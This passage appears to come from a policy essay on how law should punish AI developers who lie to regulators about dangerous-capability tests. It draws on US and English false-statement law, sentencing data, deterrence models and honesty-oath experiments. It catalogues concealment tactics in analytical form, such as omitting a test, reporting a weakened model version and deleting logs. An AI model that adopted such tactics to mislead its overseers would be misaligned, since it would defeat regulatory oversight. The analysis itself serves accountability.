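Suppose that the twelfth test triggered a safety rule. The rule requires developers to add certain safeguards as soon as any test shows substantial help, and this developer released its model without them. The regulator can fine it $1 million for that breach, which is within the range of the fines in recent American AI statutes. A legislator then has to decide how much more the developer should pay for reporting that "testing found no such capability". The law often punishes a cover-up more than the underlying offense when that offense is minor, but usually not when it is serious, despite the saying that the cover-up is worse than the crime.

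### Maximum penalties compared

In the U.S. Code, most cover-up offenses have a fixed maximum penalty, such as five years under Section 1001 and twenty under Section 1519, whatever the liar was hiding. Maximums for the underlying offenses run from a small fine to life in prison, so whether the lie carries a heavier maximum than the offense it hides depends mostly on that offense.

| Underlying offense | Maximum for that offense | Maximum for the lie or concealment | Which is heavier |
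|---|---|---|---|
| First breach of US food and drug law, without intent to defraud | 1 year | 5 years (Section 1001) or 20 (Section 1519) | The lie |
| Discharge that breaches the US Clean Water Act | 1 year if negligent, 3 if knowing | 2 years for a false report under the same act | Depends on the polluter's state of mind |
| US securities fraud | 25 years | 5 or 20 years | The fraud |
| Speeding on an English motorway | A fine, penalty points and possibly a driving ban | Life, for perverting the course of justice | The lie |
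| Breach of EU competition law | 10% of the company's annual turnover | 1% of turnover, for misleading information | The breach |

The Clean Water Act is unusual because Congress wrote a false-report offense specifically for it and set the penalty between those for careless and deliberate pollution. A polluter who lies can also be charged with the general offenses, which carry higher maximum penalties.

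The gap is widest in England. Parliament never set a maximum sentence for perverting the course of justice, so a court could in theory impose life imprisonment. Actual sentences are far lower, but they can exceed anything the underlying offense would bring. In 2013 a judge sentenced Chris Huhne, a former cabinet minister, and his former wife, Vicky Pryce, to eight months in prison each because she had falsely accepted the penalty points for his speeding ten years earlier, an offense that carries no prison term. Section 5 of the Perjury Act, the closer match for a false report to an AI regulator, has a maximum of two years.

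In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during its review of the WhatsApp takeover. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services, although its staff knew in 2014 that this was technically possible. The fine was well below the legal maximum, and the Commission left the merger approval in place because its decision had not depended on that claim. The case is a close precedent for AI test reports, since the false statement concerned what a company's own technology could do.

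A legislature can also tie the maximum penalty to the hidden crime instead of fixing it. The Congressional Research Service describes two federal examples. Pressuring a witness in a criminal case carries up to twenty years in prison, or the maximum for the crime on trial if that is higher. A person who helps an offender escape justice after the crime faces up to half the offender's maximum sentence, or up to fifteen years if the crime carries life imprisonment or death.

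### How US judges set the sentence

Maximum sentences are a poor guide to ordinary cases. Federal judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which give each offense a level from 1 to 43 and place each defendant in one of six categories based on past convictions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains that the level and category together determine a sentencing range in months. Judges must consult the range but may sentence outside it.

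When a court convicts someone of the underlying offense, lying about it usually counts as an aggravating factor. The rule in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Obstruction* (2005) adds two offense levels if the defendant willfully obstructed, or tried to obstruct, the investigation, prosecution or sentencing of that offense. For a first offender at level 24, this raises the range from 51–63 months to 63–78. A defendant who obstructs normally also loses the reduction of two or three levels for accepting responsibility, so the total increase is usually larger. Without the obstruction and with the full reduction, the same offender would face 37–46 months, so the lie adds 26 months to the bottom of the range.

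The commentary excludes a bare, unsworn denial of guilt from the two-level increase, and it applies the increase to other unsworn lies to investigators only if they significantly obstructed the investigators' work. Brogan's "no" would therefore have added nothing to his sentence for taking the payments, even though Section 1001 made the denial a separate felony.

Conduct before an investigation begins can count too, if it was likely to thwart the investigation. According to Judge Rossman's opinion in *United States v. Kay* (2025), a trial judge added two levels because Michael Kay, who was not allowed to possess a gun, hid one in his trunk before his arrest. Kay argued that hiding it there was unlikely to thwart the investigation. An engineer who deletes the only copy of the twelfth log on the day of the test would have a harder time making that argument.

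The calculation is different when the cover-up offense is the only conviction. Obstruction starts at level 14, or 15–21 months for a first offender. Deleting an especially important record adds two levels, and substantial interference with the administration of justice adds three, so the engineer could reach level 19, or 30–37 months. If she obstructed the investigation of a crime, the judge also subtracts six from the level for that crime and uses the result if it is higher. For a hidden crime at level 30, the result is level 24, or 51–63 months. A breach that leads only to a civil fine does not trigger this comparison, because it is not a crime.

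By contrast, a false statement under Section 1001 with no financial loss usually falls under the fraud guideline, which starts at level 6, a range of zero to six months for a first offender. The employee who wrote the false statement in the report might therefore avoid prison, while the engineer who deleted the log would probably be imprisoned for more than a year. Prosecutors have a good deal of influence over the outcome, because charging the false statement as falsification of a record could bring it under the harsher obstruction guideline.

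The guidelines are due to change on November 1, 2026, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026), but the changes are unlikely to alter this picture much. They include removing 26 rarely used provisions. The Commission's *2026 Amendment Simplification* (2026) lists the perjury guideline among those that lose a provision, but not the obstruction guideline.

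### What people convicted of these offenses receive

The latest federal figures cover fiscal year 2025. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District* groups obstruction and perjury under "administration of justice".

| Type of crime | People sentenced | Share sent to prison | Mean sentence in months | Median sentence in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration of justice | 559 | 75.5% | 13 | 9 |
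| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 5,080 | 75.1% | 22 | 12 |
| Tax | 409 | 70.2% | 17 | 12 |
| Antitrust | 18 | 50.0% | 8 | 6 |
| Food and drug | 44 | 25.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Environmental | 150 | 40.7% | 3 | 0 |

On these figures, lying is punished less severely on average than fraud or tax crime, but more severely than most regulatory crime. That matters for AI because a breach of a testing or safeguard rule looks more like an environmental offense than like fraud. But the comparison is rough. The first category probably includes offenses such as failing to appear in court, and many false statements under Section 1001 probably appear under fraud. The averages also cover different people, so they do not show what sentences the same defendant would have received for the breach and for the lie.

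Separate convictions are uncommon and becoming rarer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook* records a fall in administration-of-justice cases from 660 in 2024 to 559 in 2025, out of more than 66,000 people sentenced for all crimes. Courts more often punish obstruction by increasing the sentence for another crime. According to the Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments*, 1,355 people received the two-level increase, about 2% of those with complete records. About 96% received a reduction for accepting responsibility. Because nearly everyone gets this reduction, the reduced sentence is in effect the normal one, and the few who don't get the reduction receive a harsher sentence than normal.

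Fines are a small part of the punishment for these offenses. Judges fined 96 of the 559 people in the administration-of-justice category, and the median fine was $2,500 in the 83 cases with a recorded amount. Prison is the main threat to an individual, but a company cannot go to prison, so a rule for developers has to set fines at the right level.

### How large a penalty makes lying unprofitable

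A simple model shows how large the penalty for lying has to be. Let S be the sanction for the breach and L the extra sanction for the lie. Let p be the chance that the regulator discovers and proves the breach if the developer reports truthfully, and q the chance if the developer lies. p can be well below 1, because an overworked regulator may miss the significance of the twelfth test or fail to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

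The truthful developer expects to pay pS. The lying developer expects to pay q(S + L), on the assumption that whoever proves the breach can also prove the lie. Lying does not pay when

q(S + L) ≥ pS, which rearranges to L ≥ S(p − q)/q.

Suppose the penalty for the underlying violation (S) is $1 million and the chance of discovery if the developer is honest (p) is 0.6. Honesty then costs the developer $600,000 on average. If a lie cuts the chance of discovery to 0.2 and carries no penalty of its own, lying costs only $200,000 on average. An extra $2 million penalty for the lie removes this advantage, since a 0.2 chance of paying $3 million also averages $600,000. If the lie cuts the chance to 0.05, the extra penalty has to be $11 million.

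| Chance of discovery after a lie (q) | Extra sanction needed (L) | Extra sanction needed if admitting the breach halves S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the lie changes nothing) | None | None |
| 0.2 | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.05 | $11 million | $5 million |

The required penalty depends on both how serious the breach is and how well the lie works. If the regulator proves the breach, a liar must pay p/q times as much as an honest offender, which is three times as much in the middle row and twelve times in the bottom row. This gives some support to the saying about cover-ups, because if lies are effective, the penalty for the lie has to exceed the penalty for the breach. A law can therefore rationally punish a small breach lightly and a lie about it severely.

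It also shows how little the EU's ceilings achieve on their own. An extra sanction of one-tenth of S deters only lies that reduce the chance of discovery by less than about 9%, for example from 0.6 to 0.55. The European Commission can also deter lies by searching company premises, treating obstruction as a reason to increase the fine for the breach, and exempting the first cartel member to confess from fines. An AI regulator that copied the 1% ceiling without those powers would have a weak rule.

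US criminal law may also fall short. A company convicted of a felony normally faces a fine of up to $500,000 per offense, far below $2 million. The maximum can instead be set at twice the gain or loss from the crime. If a court valued the developer's gain at the full $1 million it hoped to avoid, the fine could reach $2 million, enough for the middle row but not the bottom one. A maximum of twice the avoided sanction is enough only if the chance of discovery after the lie is at least a third of what it was before.

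S must also include losses beyond the official fine. If a truthful report would lead the regulator to delay a profitable model, costing the developer $50 million, S is at least $50 million and the required L in the middle row is $100 million. A fixed statutory fine that looks large to a legislator could be trivial compared with the value of an early release.

The top row describes a case like Brogan's, in which investigators already have the records. But p and q must be the speaker's own estimates of the chances before answering, so deterring people in Brogan's position still requires some penalty.

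The penalty must be higher if courts sometimes mistake honest reports for lies. Let e be the chance of that mistake. The honest developer then expects to pay pS + eL, and the condition becomes L ≥ S(p − q)/(q − e). If e is 0.02, the penalty in the bottom row rises from $11 million to about $18 million. If e is as large as q, no penalty is high enough, because raising it adds at least as much to an honest developer's expected payment as to a dishonest one's. This risk is greater for AI test reports than for reports of how much a factory discharged, because experts can disagree about whether a model gave "substantial help". This is another reason to reserve the heaviest penalties for claims about plain facts, such as whether the developer ran a test.

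A penalty for lying can also deter the breach itself only up to a point. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, points out that an offender can always choose not to cover up, and then faces only the penalty for the underlying offense. In the example, once L reaches $2 million, lying has no advantage and the breach costs $600,000 on average. Raising L to $20 million does not change that cost. A legislator who thinks too many developers release models without safeguards has to raise S or p instead.

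### Heavier penalties and better concealment

The model treats q as fixed, but a developer can spend money to lower it. The economist Arun Malik made this point about penalties in general in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990). He argued that a larger fine gives those who still offend a reason to spend more on avoiding it, and that this spending is wasteful for society. He was responding to earlier theory, which had suggested that governments could deter crime most cheaply with very large fines and few inspectors.

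Sanchirico extends the argument to the penalty for lying. Punishing a lie more severely gives people who still lie more reason to hide it, and punishing the hiding gives them more reason to hide that too. In one of his examples, the rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, then lied at her perjury trial about having done so. In another of his examples, the investment bank Morgan Stanley failed to produce emails that a court had ordered it to produce, then held back documents about that failure.

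Suppose the developer in the running case could cut q from 0.2 to 0.05 by deleting the access records that show who opened the twelfth log. With no penalty for lying, the deletion would save the developer $150,000 on average. With an extra sanction L of $2 million, it would save $450,000, and with L at $11 million, it would save $1.8 million. If the deletion costs less than $450,000, the $2 million sanction no longer deters the lie. The legislator can raise the penalty again, but that makes further concealment more valuable.

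Punishing the deletion of the access records too could backfire. Sanchirico argues that even an equal penalty for every layer of concealment can encourage more of it. In his example, an offender spends $1,000 on hiding an earlier cover-up. This lowers the chance of punishment for that cover-up by two percentage points and raises the chance of punishment for the new concealment by one. If every cover-up carries a $400,000 fine, the expected fine for the earlier cover-up falls by $8,000 and the expected fine for the new one rises by $4,000. The offender gains $4,000, before subtracting the $1,000 spent. If the fine is $1 million, that gain rises to $10,000. Penalties that rise with each layer would solve the problem in theory, but Sanchirico doubts that any legal system could administer them.

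Sanchirico accepts that penalties for lying help to deter the underlying offense, because they make it harder to get away with. He also accepts that a higher penalty reduces concealment by some people, because those who decide not to lie have no lie to hide, while increasing it by others. His theory leaves open the empirical question of which effect is larger. His argument is most worrying in the case of developers already skilled at hiding evidence, and less so in the case of an ordinary employee deciding whether to sign a false report.

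Sanchirico prefers to make lying harder to get away with. A successful liar has to anticipate every record and witness that an investigator might consult, which Sanchirico estimates takes at least as much work as exposing the lie. Investigators can add to that work, for example by questioning colleagues separately before they can agree on a story. For AI, having an independent custodian keep a copy of the test logs would also make lying harder. If the copy raised q from 0.05 to 0.2, the penalty needed to deter the lie would fall from $11 million to $2 million. The copy would also reduce the risk of punishing honest mistakes, because it would show what the developer knew.

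Some ways of avoiding detection are not crimes. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* analyzes offenders who can choose between punishable methods, such as destroying evidence, and methods that the law cannot easily punish, such as never creating it. Punishing the first kind does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall and may not improve deterrence of the main offense. A developer that faces an $11 million penalty for misreporting the twelfth test can stop after the eleventh and truthfully report that "testing found no such capability." A heavy penalty for false reports therefore needs to be paired with a rule about which tests developers must run. Otherwise, developers may avoid false reports by running fewer tests.

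### Making it worthwhile to correct a lie

A penalty that deters lying can also discourage a developer that has lied from correcting the record. Suppose the developer has already filed the false report, the penalty for lying, L, is $2 million, and the chance of discovery is 0.2. Saying nothing costs the developer $600,000 on average. If it corrects the report, it proves the case against itself and pays the full $3 million. Even if the regulator waives the penalty for lying, the developer still pays the $1 million fine for the breach, which is more than the average cost of silence. Correcting the report costs less than silence only if the regulator also reduces that fine to less than $600,000.

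This is a weakness of the recantation defense in Section 1623(d), which forgives the perjury but not whatever the witness was hiding. The defense works best for witnesses who lied to protect someone else, or from embarrassment, and have no other charge to fear. Most appeals courts also read the defense as expiring early. The federal appeals court in Washington defended that reading in *Moore* (1979), on the ground that a witness could otherwise lie freely and recant only after learning that the authorities had found out. In the model, an offender who can always cancel L just before discovery effectively does not face L.

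A regulator could make the deadline more useful by waiving the penalty for any false report that the developer corrects within thirty days, provided nobody has begun to ask about the matter. An early deadline gives the developer a reason to check its report soon after filing. The employee who discovers the twelfth log in the second week can also give her managers a better argument for correcting the report than she could under Section 1001, where correction is no defense.

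Discounts for admitting the breach address the problem more directly. If an honest developer in the first example pays only half of S, it expects to pay $300,000, and the required L falls from $2 million to $0.5 million. This assumes the regulator still acts on only 60% of admissions. If every admission leads to a fine, the honest developer expects to pay $500,000 and L has to be $1.5 million, compared with $4 million without the discount.

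A drawback of the discount in the first version is that it also halves the expected fine for releasing a model without safeguards, from $600,000 to $300,000. A legislator could restore the original expected fine by doubling S to $2 million and halving it for developers that admit the breach. L would then have to be $1 million. An honest developer would risk a $1 million fine and a liar a $3 million one, as they did when S was $1 million and L was $2 million. For this choice, rewarding honesty and punishing lying therefore create the same gap between the two fines. They differ for a developer that stays silent, which would lose the reward but would not be punished for lying.

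Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed the general case in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They proposed charging offenders who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they would expect if they kept quiet. Offenders then prefer to report, deterrence hardly changes, and the government saves the cost of finding them. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit because a small, certain penalty replaces a large, uncertain one. In the running case, the regulator would have to reduce the fine to just under $200,000 if lying carried no penalty. If the penalty for lying, L, were $2 million, the regulator could offer a smaller discount and charge just under $600,000.

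The scheme works less well when developers differ in how well they can hide a breach. With L at $2 million, a developer whose chance of discovery is 0.05 expects to pay only $150,000 if it says nothing, so it will not accept the $600,000 offer. An offer low enough to attract it would be too lenient on developers who hide breaches badly. Sanchirico, discussing a later version of the scheme by Robert Innes, adds that a confession can also help conceal other violations. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency program that reduces penalties for self-reported violations, companies have mostly reported minor ones, possibly to keep inspectors away from something larger. A developer might likewise report a late form to look cooperative while the twelfth log stays hidden, so a regulator should limit the discount to the violation the developer describes.

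Regulators do offer such discounts, including for obstruction. In 2024 the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, a US company, €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor during an inspection. The Commission had already halved the fine because the company admitted the deletion and helped investigators recover the messages. Inspectors had noticed the problem by then, so the reduction rewarded help with repairing the damage more than candor. It still gave the company a reason not to follow the deletion with a lie, the sequence that worries Sanchirico.

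### Whether an oath makes people more honest

All of these calculations assume that people lie whenever they expect to gain from it. Many don't, and an oath might strengthen their reluctance at almost no cost. If signing an oath makes lying feel as bad to the decision-maker as losing $100,000, the required L in the model falls from $2 million to $1.5 million. The reduction is five times the $100,000 because a liar feels the discomfort every time but pays the penalty only one time in five.

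Nicolas Jacquemet, Stéphane Luchini, Julie Rosaz and a colleague tested the effect of a solemn oath to tell the truth in *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019). Participants could send false messages for money, and some signed the oath first. The oath cut lying by about half when the instructions called a false message a lie, but had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral. People under oath also took longer to decide, which suggests that they thought about the choice instead of forgetting the oath once they had signed it.

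The same team ran a similar experiment with students at a French business school, in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (2021). The oath made them more truthful when a lie would have hurt the other player, but not when both players would gain from it. An oath might fail in the same way in AI testing, where a private auditor who wants to keep a client and a developer who wants a clean report may both expect to gain from a misleading sentence that endangers other people.

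Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2025). More than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they could keep more money by underreporting their income for tax. The researchers compared 21 oaths with no oath. Ten oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and experts failed to predict which would work best.

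Where people sign a form seems to matter less than researchers once thought. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. A 2020 study by the same team and two colleagues failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021 after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

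The oaths in these experiments carried no threat of prosecution, so the results show that some oaths have a moral effect apart from the fear of punishment. But the sums were small, and the experiments don't show how large the effect would be for an executive with a billion-dollar release at stake. In a company, the person who signs may also not be the person who gains. If the head of testing refuses to swear to the sentence about the twelve tests, her managers can ask someone who has never seen the twelfth log to sign instead. A rule that requires an oath should therefore specify who takes it, and the obvious choice is the person who supervised the tests.

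## False, misleading or silent: what counts as a lie

The sentence "Testing found no such capability" is false because the twelfth test found one. But a developer could also hide that test while filing a report in which every sentence is true. Whether that would break the law depends largely on whether the statute bans "false" statements, "misleading" statements or any attempt to convey a false impression.

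A false statement asserts something untrue. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out, as when a report describes eleven reassuring tests but omits a twelfth. Concealment by a scheme means actively hiding a fact, such as by renumbering the tests so that nobody notices a gap. Silence means saying nothing about the subject.

The concealment clause of Section 1001 is narrow because it covers only people who had a specific duty to disclose. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had asked his agency's ethics officers whether he could join a lobbyist's golf trip to Scotland. He had not told them everything about the lobbyist's interest in the agency's property. Prosecutors argued that a person who starts talking to the government on a subject must disclose all the relevant facts,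 but the court found no such duty. The clause therefore doesn't generally ban half-truths, and prosecutors who want to charge one usually have to argue that it was a false statement.

### A true answer about a Swiss bank account

The Supreme Court dealt with half-truths under oath in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. The company sought protection from its creditors, and in 1966 a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said he did not. The lawyer then asked if he ever had. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

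Both answers were true. But Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and more than $180,000 had passed through it. A jury convicted him of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that half of the truth can also be "a lie by negative implication".

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Chief Justice Burger accepted that in casual conversation a listener might take the answer to mean that Bronston had never had a personal account. But the perjury statute punishes a witness who states something he does not believe, and Burger would not extend it to a witness who merely implies it. He thought the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had answered a question about himself by talking about his company, and one more question would have exposed the account in Geneva.

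Burger was also concerned about honest witnesses. Witnesses often misunderstand a question or answer a slightly different one. If intent to mislead were enough for perjury, jurors would have to guess why a witness gave each stray answer, and people might become reluctant to testify.

Lawyers call the resulting rule the literal-truth defense, but it is narrower than that name suggests. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a man who enters a store fifty times in a day and, when someone asks how often he went in, says five. Burger doubted that this answer was technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. If the regulator's form asks how many tests the developer ran, and the developer ran twelve but writes "eleven", it can't defend itself by saying that it did run eleven.

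Burger also quoted a commentary on the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, to distinguish perjury from fraud. According to the commentary, the law goes "rather far" in punishing fraudsters who create false impressions out of true statements, because a fraudster usually selects and arranges the statements himself, while lawyers and the judge largely control what a witness can say in court.

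By that reasoning, a developer's report is more like a sales brochure than testimony, because the developer chooses which tests to describe, in what order and in how much detail, and no lawyer is present to ask about any it left out. Several appeals courts have nevertheless applied the literal-truth defense to unsworn statements under Section 1001.

### "I borrowed $110,000"

In 2025 the Supreme Court considered a half-truth told outside court. Patrick Daley Thompson, a Chicago politician, had borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), he borrowed another $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) hired a company to collect the bank's loans, and the company sent Thompson an invoice for about $269,000, including interest. Thompson told the company and two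 FDIC contractors that he had borrowed $110,000.

A jury convicted him under Section 1014 of Title 18, which covers false statements made to influence the FDIC and various lenders, and he served four months in prison. He conceded that his statements might have misled people, but argued that they were not false, because he had borrowed $110,000 and never said that was all he had borrowed. The lower courts held that a misleading statement was enough for a conviction.

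The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to Amy Howe's *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges*, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that "false" means "not true", so a misleading but true statement can't be a false statement. Congress had used the word "misleading" in other statutes when it wanted to cover more. The ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren’t illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says* quotes his remark that people have many words for "shady statements" and that this statute contains only one of them.

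Thompson had not necessarily won, because Roberts sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether a reasonable jury could find the statements false in context. Justice Jackson wrote separately that the jury had already found them false, since the trial judge had told it to convict only if they were false.

How much context counts in deciding whether a statement is false may matter more to AI developers than the holding in the Supreme Court's *Patrick D. Thompson v. United States* (2025). At oral argument, Justice Kagan imagined telling an American audience that she had made a hundred thousand dollars when she meant Canadian dollars, which she thought would simply be false. Justice Jackson asked about a child who eats ten cookies and admits to three. Thompson's lawyer agreed that the answer is false if the child's mother asked how many, but not if she asked whether the child had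 eaten any. In his view, a court should look only at the question, the answer and the objective facts. The government's lawyer wanted courts to also consider the purpose of the conversation and what the parties had said earlier. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion treats at least some context as relevant but does not choose between these two positions.

*Thompson* interprets only Section 1014, but *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability*, a memo from the law firm Cadwalader, predicts that the decision will affect cases under similar criminal statutes. Section 1001 doesn't use the word "misleading" either, but it covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones, so a prosecutor could argue that it includes a half-truth told to deceive. A developer that had written "eleven tests found no such capability" would cite both *Bronston* and *Thompson* in its defense.

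### The cake and the dessert

Securities law expressly bans half-truths. Under Rule 10b-5(b), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, a person buying or selling securities may not make an untrue statement of a material fact, or omit a material fact needed to keep his statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether the second prohibition, the one on half-truths, also covers silence.

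A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule limiting ships' fuel to 0.5% sulfur by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that an SEC regulation, Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue.

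The Court held unanimously that a failure to disclose does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5(b), even when another rule required the disclosure. The investor must identify a statement by the company and show that the omission made it misleading. In an illustration quoted by Courthouse News, Justice Sotomayor compares a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

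Moab replied that investors know companies must report bad trends, so when a company reports none, they reasonably conclude that there are none. The Court thought this argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general duty of disclosure. It pointed out that Congress had penalized silence elsewhere, in Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for leaving a required fact out of the document they file before selling shares to the public. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself, so *Macquarie* limits private lawsuits more than it limits the regulator.

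After *Macquarie*, a court is unlikely to treat an AI developer's silence as a misleading statement unless the statute says so. A regulator might want to use Moab's argument when a developer that must report dangerous test results reports nothing, because officials may well assume that it found nothing. But the regulator would have to charge a breach of the duty to report instead.

### Which falsehoods matter

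Most of these offenses also require the statement to be material, and courts usually use the materiality test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Kungys v. United States* (1988). The government wanted to revoke the citizenship of Juozas Kungys, whom it accused of taking part in the murder of Lithuanian civilians during the Second World War. He had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for naturalization.

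The Court found no evidence that his true date and place of birth mattered to his eligibility, or that the truth would predictably have led officials to another fact that did. The government also argued that true answers would have contradicted his 1947 visa application, which gave the same false details. The Court rejected that argument because the misrepresentation itself must be capable of affecting the decision.

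Suppose the developer describes the twelfth test accurately but misnames the contractor that ran it. The name alone would not affect the decision on release. Now suppose the report had instead left out the test's result, and the contractor held a copy of the log. The correct name would predictably have led officials to the result, so the false one would probably be material. Materiality is easier to prove in an investigation. The Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*, an archived guide for prosecutors, treats a false statement as material if it could interfere with a grand jury's line of inquiry.

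In *Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the jury must decide whether a statement was material when materiality is part of the offense. The trial judge had told jurors that false statements in federal mortgage documents were material as a matter of law. The Court kept the definition of materiality from *Kungys*, which both sides had agreed to use, as the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 911 Materiality* notes. It divided the problem into three questions: what the defendant said, what the agency was trying to decide, and whether the statement was material to that decision.

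A jury in the developer's case might hear one expert testify that a single success in twelve runs proves the capability and another testify that it was a fluke. The jury would only have to decide whether the twelfth result could have affected the regulator's decision, which is much easier for people with no technical training than deciding which expert was right.

It could be harder to identify what the agency was trying to decide. Some AI rules require a developer to publish a report on its website, and no official makes a decision based on it. The *Kungys* test assumes a decision-making body, so a statute of that kind needs another definition of materiality. Legislators could adapt the one in securities law, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

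A materiality requirement matters most when a statute's wording is broad. The Supreme Court (1997) held in *Wells* that Section 1014 has no such requirement. If that section had also covered misleading statements, a true remark meant to give a bank a slightly wrong impression could have been a federal crime, even on a trivial subject. Thompson's lawyer made this argument against the government. A legislator who adds "misleading" to an AI candor rule should therefore add "material" too.

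### Three wordings applied to the developer's report

The table applies three wordings of an AI candor rule to different versions of the developer's report. The narrowest bans materially "false" statements. A broader one also bans materially "misleading" statements, as California's frontier AI statute does. The broadest bans "conveying a false impression" on a material point by any means, including conduct. In every version, the author knows the facts and wants to hide them, and no separate rule requires the developer to disclose each test.

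| What the developer does | "False" | "Misleading" | "Conveying a false impression" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "eleven of twelve runs found no such capability" | No | Arguably | Probably |
| Writes "we found no evidence" after a test that did not work | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Reports results for its weakest version and identifies the version | No | Probably | Yes |
| Reports the same results as those of "the model" | Probably | Yes | Yes |
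| Gives evaluators a weakened copy without describing it | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Visibly blacks out the twelfth run | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| Removes the twelfth run and leaves no gap | Only if the report claims to be complete | Yes | Yes |
| Says nothing | No | No | Rarely |

"Eleven of twelve" is the hardest case for a prosecutor because the phrase draws attention to the twelfth run, and under *Bronston* an alert official is supposed to ask what happened in it. Under a ban on misleading statements, the prosecutor would argue that many readers would assume the twelfth run had crashed or been inconclusive.

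The fraction may also make the danger seem smaller than it is. If the developer ran the same test twelve times and the model's true rate of helping is about one in twelve, a user who tries twenty times has about an 82% chance of getting help at least once. If each run used a different method and only the twelfth worked, a user who knows that method might succeed every time. The case against the developer would be much stronger if the developer had added "so the risk is low".

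"We found no evidence" may be accurate even when nobody could have found any. Suppose a developer runs twelve tests for a hazardous capability. Only the twelfth is demanding enough to bring it out, but a software fault cuts off the model's answers before they reach the hazardous steps. If the staff know about the fault and still write "we found no evidence", the statement is accurate but misleading, because readers will assume that the developer looked properly. A ban on false statements would more easily cover "all twelve tests found no evidence", because a jury could decide that a test that did not work was not a test. That second statement would plainly be false if nobody had run the twelfth test at all.

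A developer that tests several versions of a model and reports only the weakest has a similar choice of words. "The March version showed no such capability" is true if that version showed none. "The model showed no such capability" is probably false in a report about a stronger version that the developer is about to release, for the same reason as in Kagan's example of the hundred thousand dollars. The developer knows that readers will take "the model" to mean the version about to be released.

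A developer could also give the evaluators a weakened copy of its model and let them draw their own conclusions. In *Williams* (1982), which Cadwalader's memo discusses, the Supreme Court reversed a Section 1014 conviction over bad checks because a check is not a statement that can be true or false. A model handed over without a description may not be a statement either. The Model Penal Code makes it an offense to mislead an official by submitting a sample, specimen or other object that the person knows to be false. To cover this case, a legislature could add AI models to that list, which would be clearer than a general ban on false impressions.

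A visible redaction usually deceives nobody, since the official can see that something is missing and ask for it. But the developer would be lying if it marked the blacked-out run as a trade secret when it had really hidden the run because of its result. Removing the run and renumbering the rest is much worse, and is a good example of concealment by a scheme.

Complete silence violates none of the three bans unless the circumstances give it a meaning. If developers must list on a form every test that showed substantial help, and leave the box blank if there were none, a developer who had such a test but left the box blank has made a false statement. Without such a form, legislators who want to punish silence need to create a duty to speak.

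### The case for narrow wording

The argument for banning only false statements begins with fair notice. People should be able to tell whether a sentence is a crime before they write it. Thompson's lawyer, appearing before the Supreme Court for the first time, gave the example of adding "Supreme Court advocate" to his website in bold capitals. The words would be true, he said, but misleading to a client comparing him with the Court's regular advocates. Justice Alito called this "mildly misleading" at best. It is hard to say how misleading such a claim would have to be to deserve a prison sentence.

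Experts disagree about what counts as substantial help, which makes the problem worse for AI test reports. A scientist who suspects that the twelfth test was scored too generously may leave the result out of a summary until someone has repeated the test. Every summary omits something, and after an accident any omission can look sinister. Developers frightened by a ban on misleading statements may overwhelm the regulator with thousands of pages of caveats.

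A law that bans half-truths but does not require disclosure may also lead developers to say less. A developer that writes "eleven of twelve" takes a legal risk that it could avoid by never mentioning the tests, though the regulator would then learn less.

These are serious objections, but most concern careless or honest authors. A rule that requires both materiality and an intent to deceive would protect a scientist who left out a doubtful result in good faith. Companies that sell securities have worked under a ban on half-truths for decades and still publish a great deal. But they have expensive lawyers, and disclosure rules limit their ability to respond to the ban by staying silent.

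### The case for broad wording

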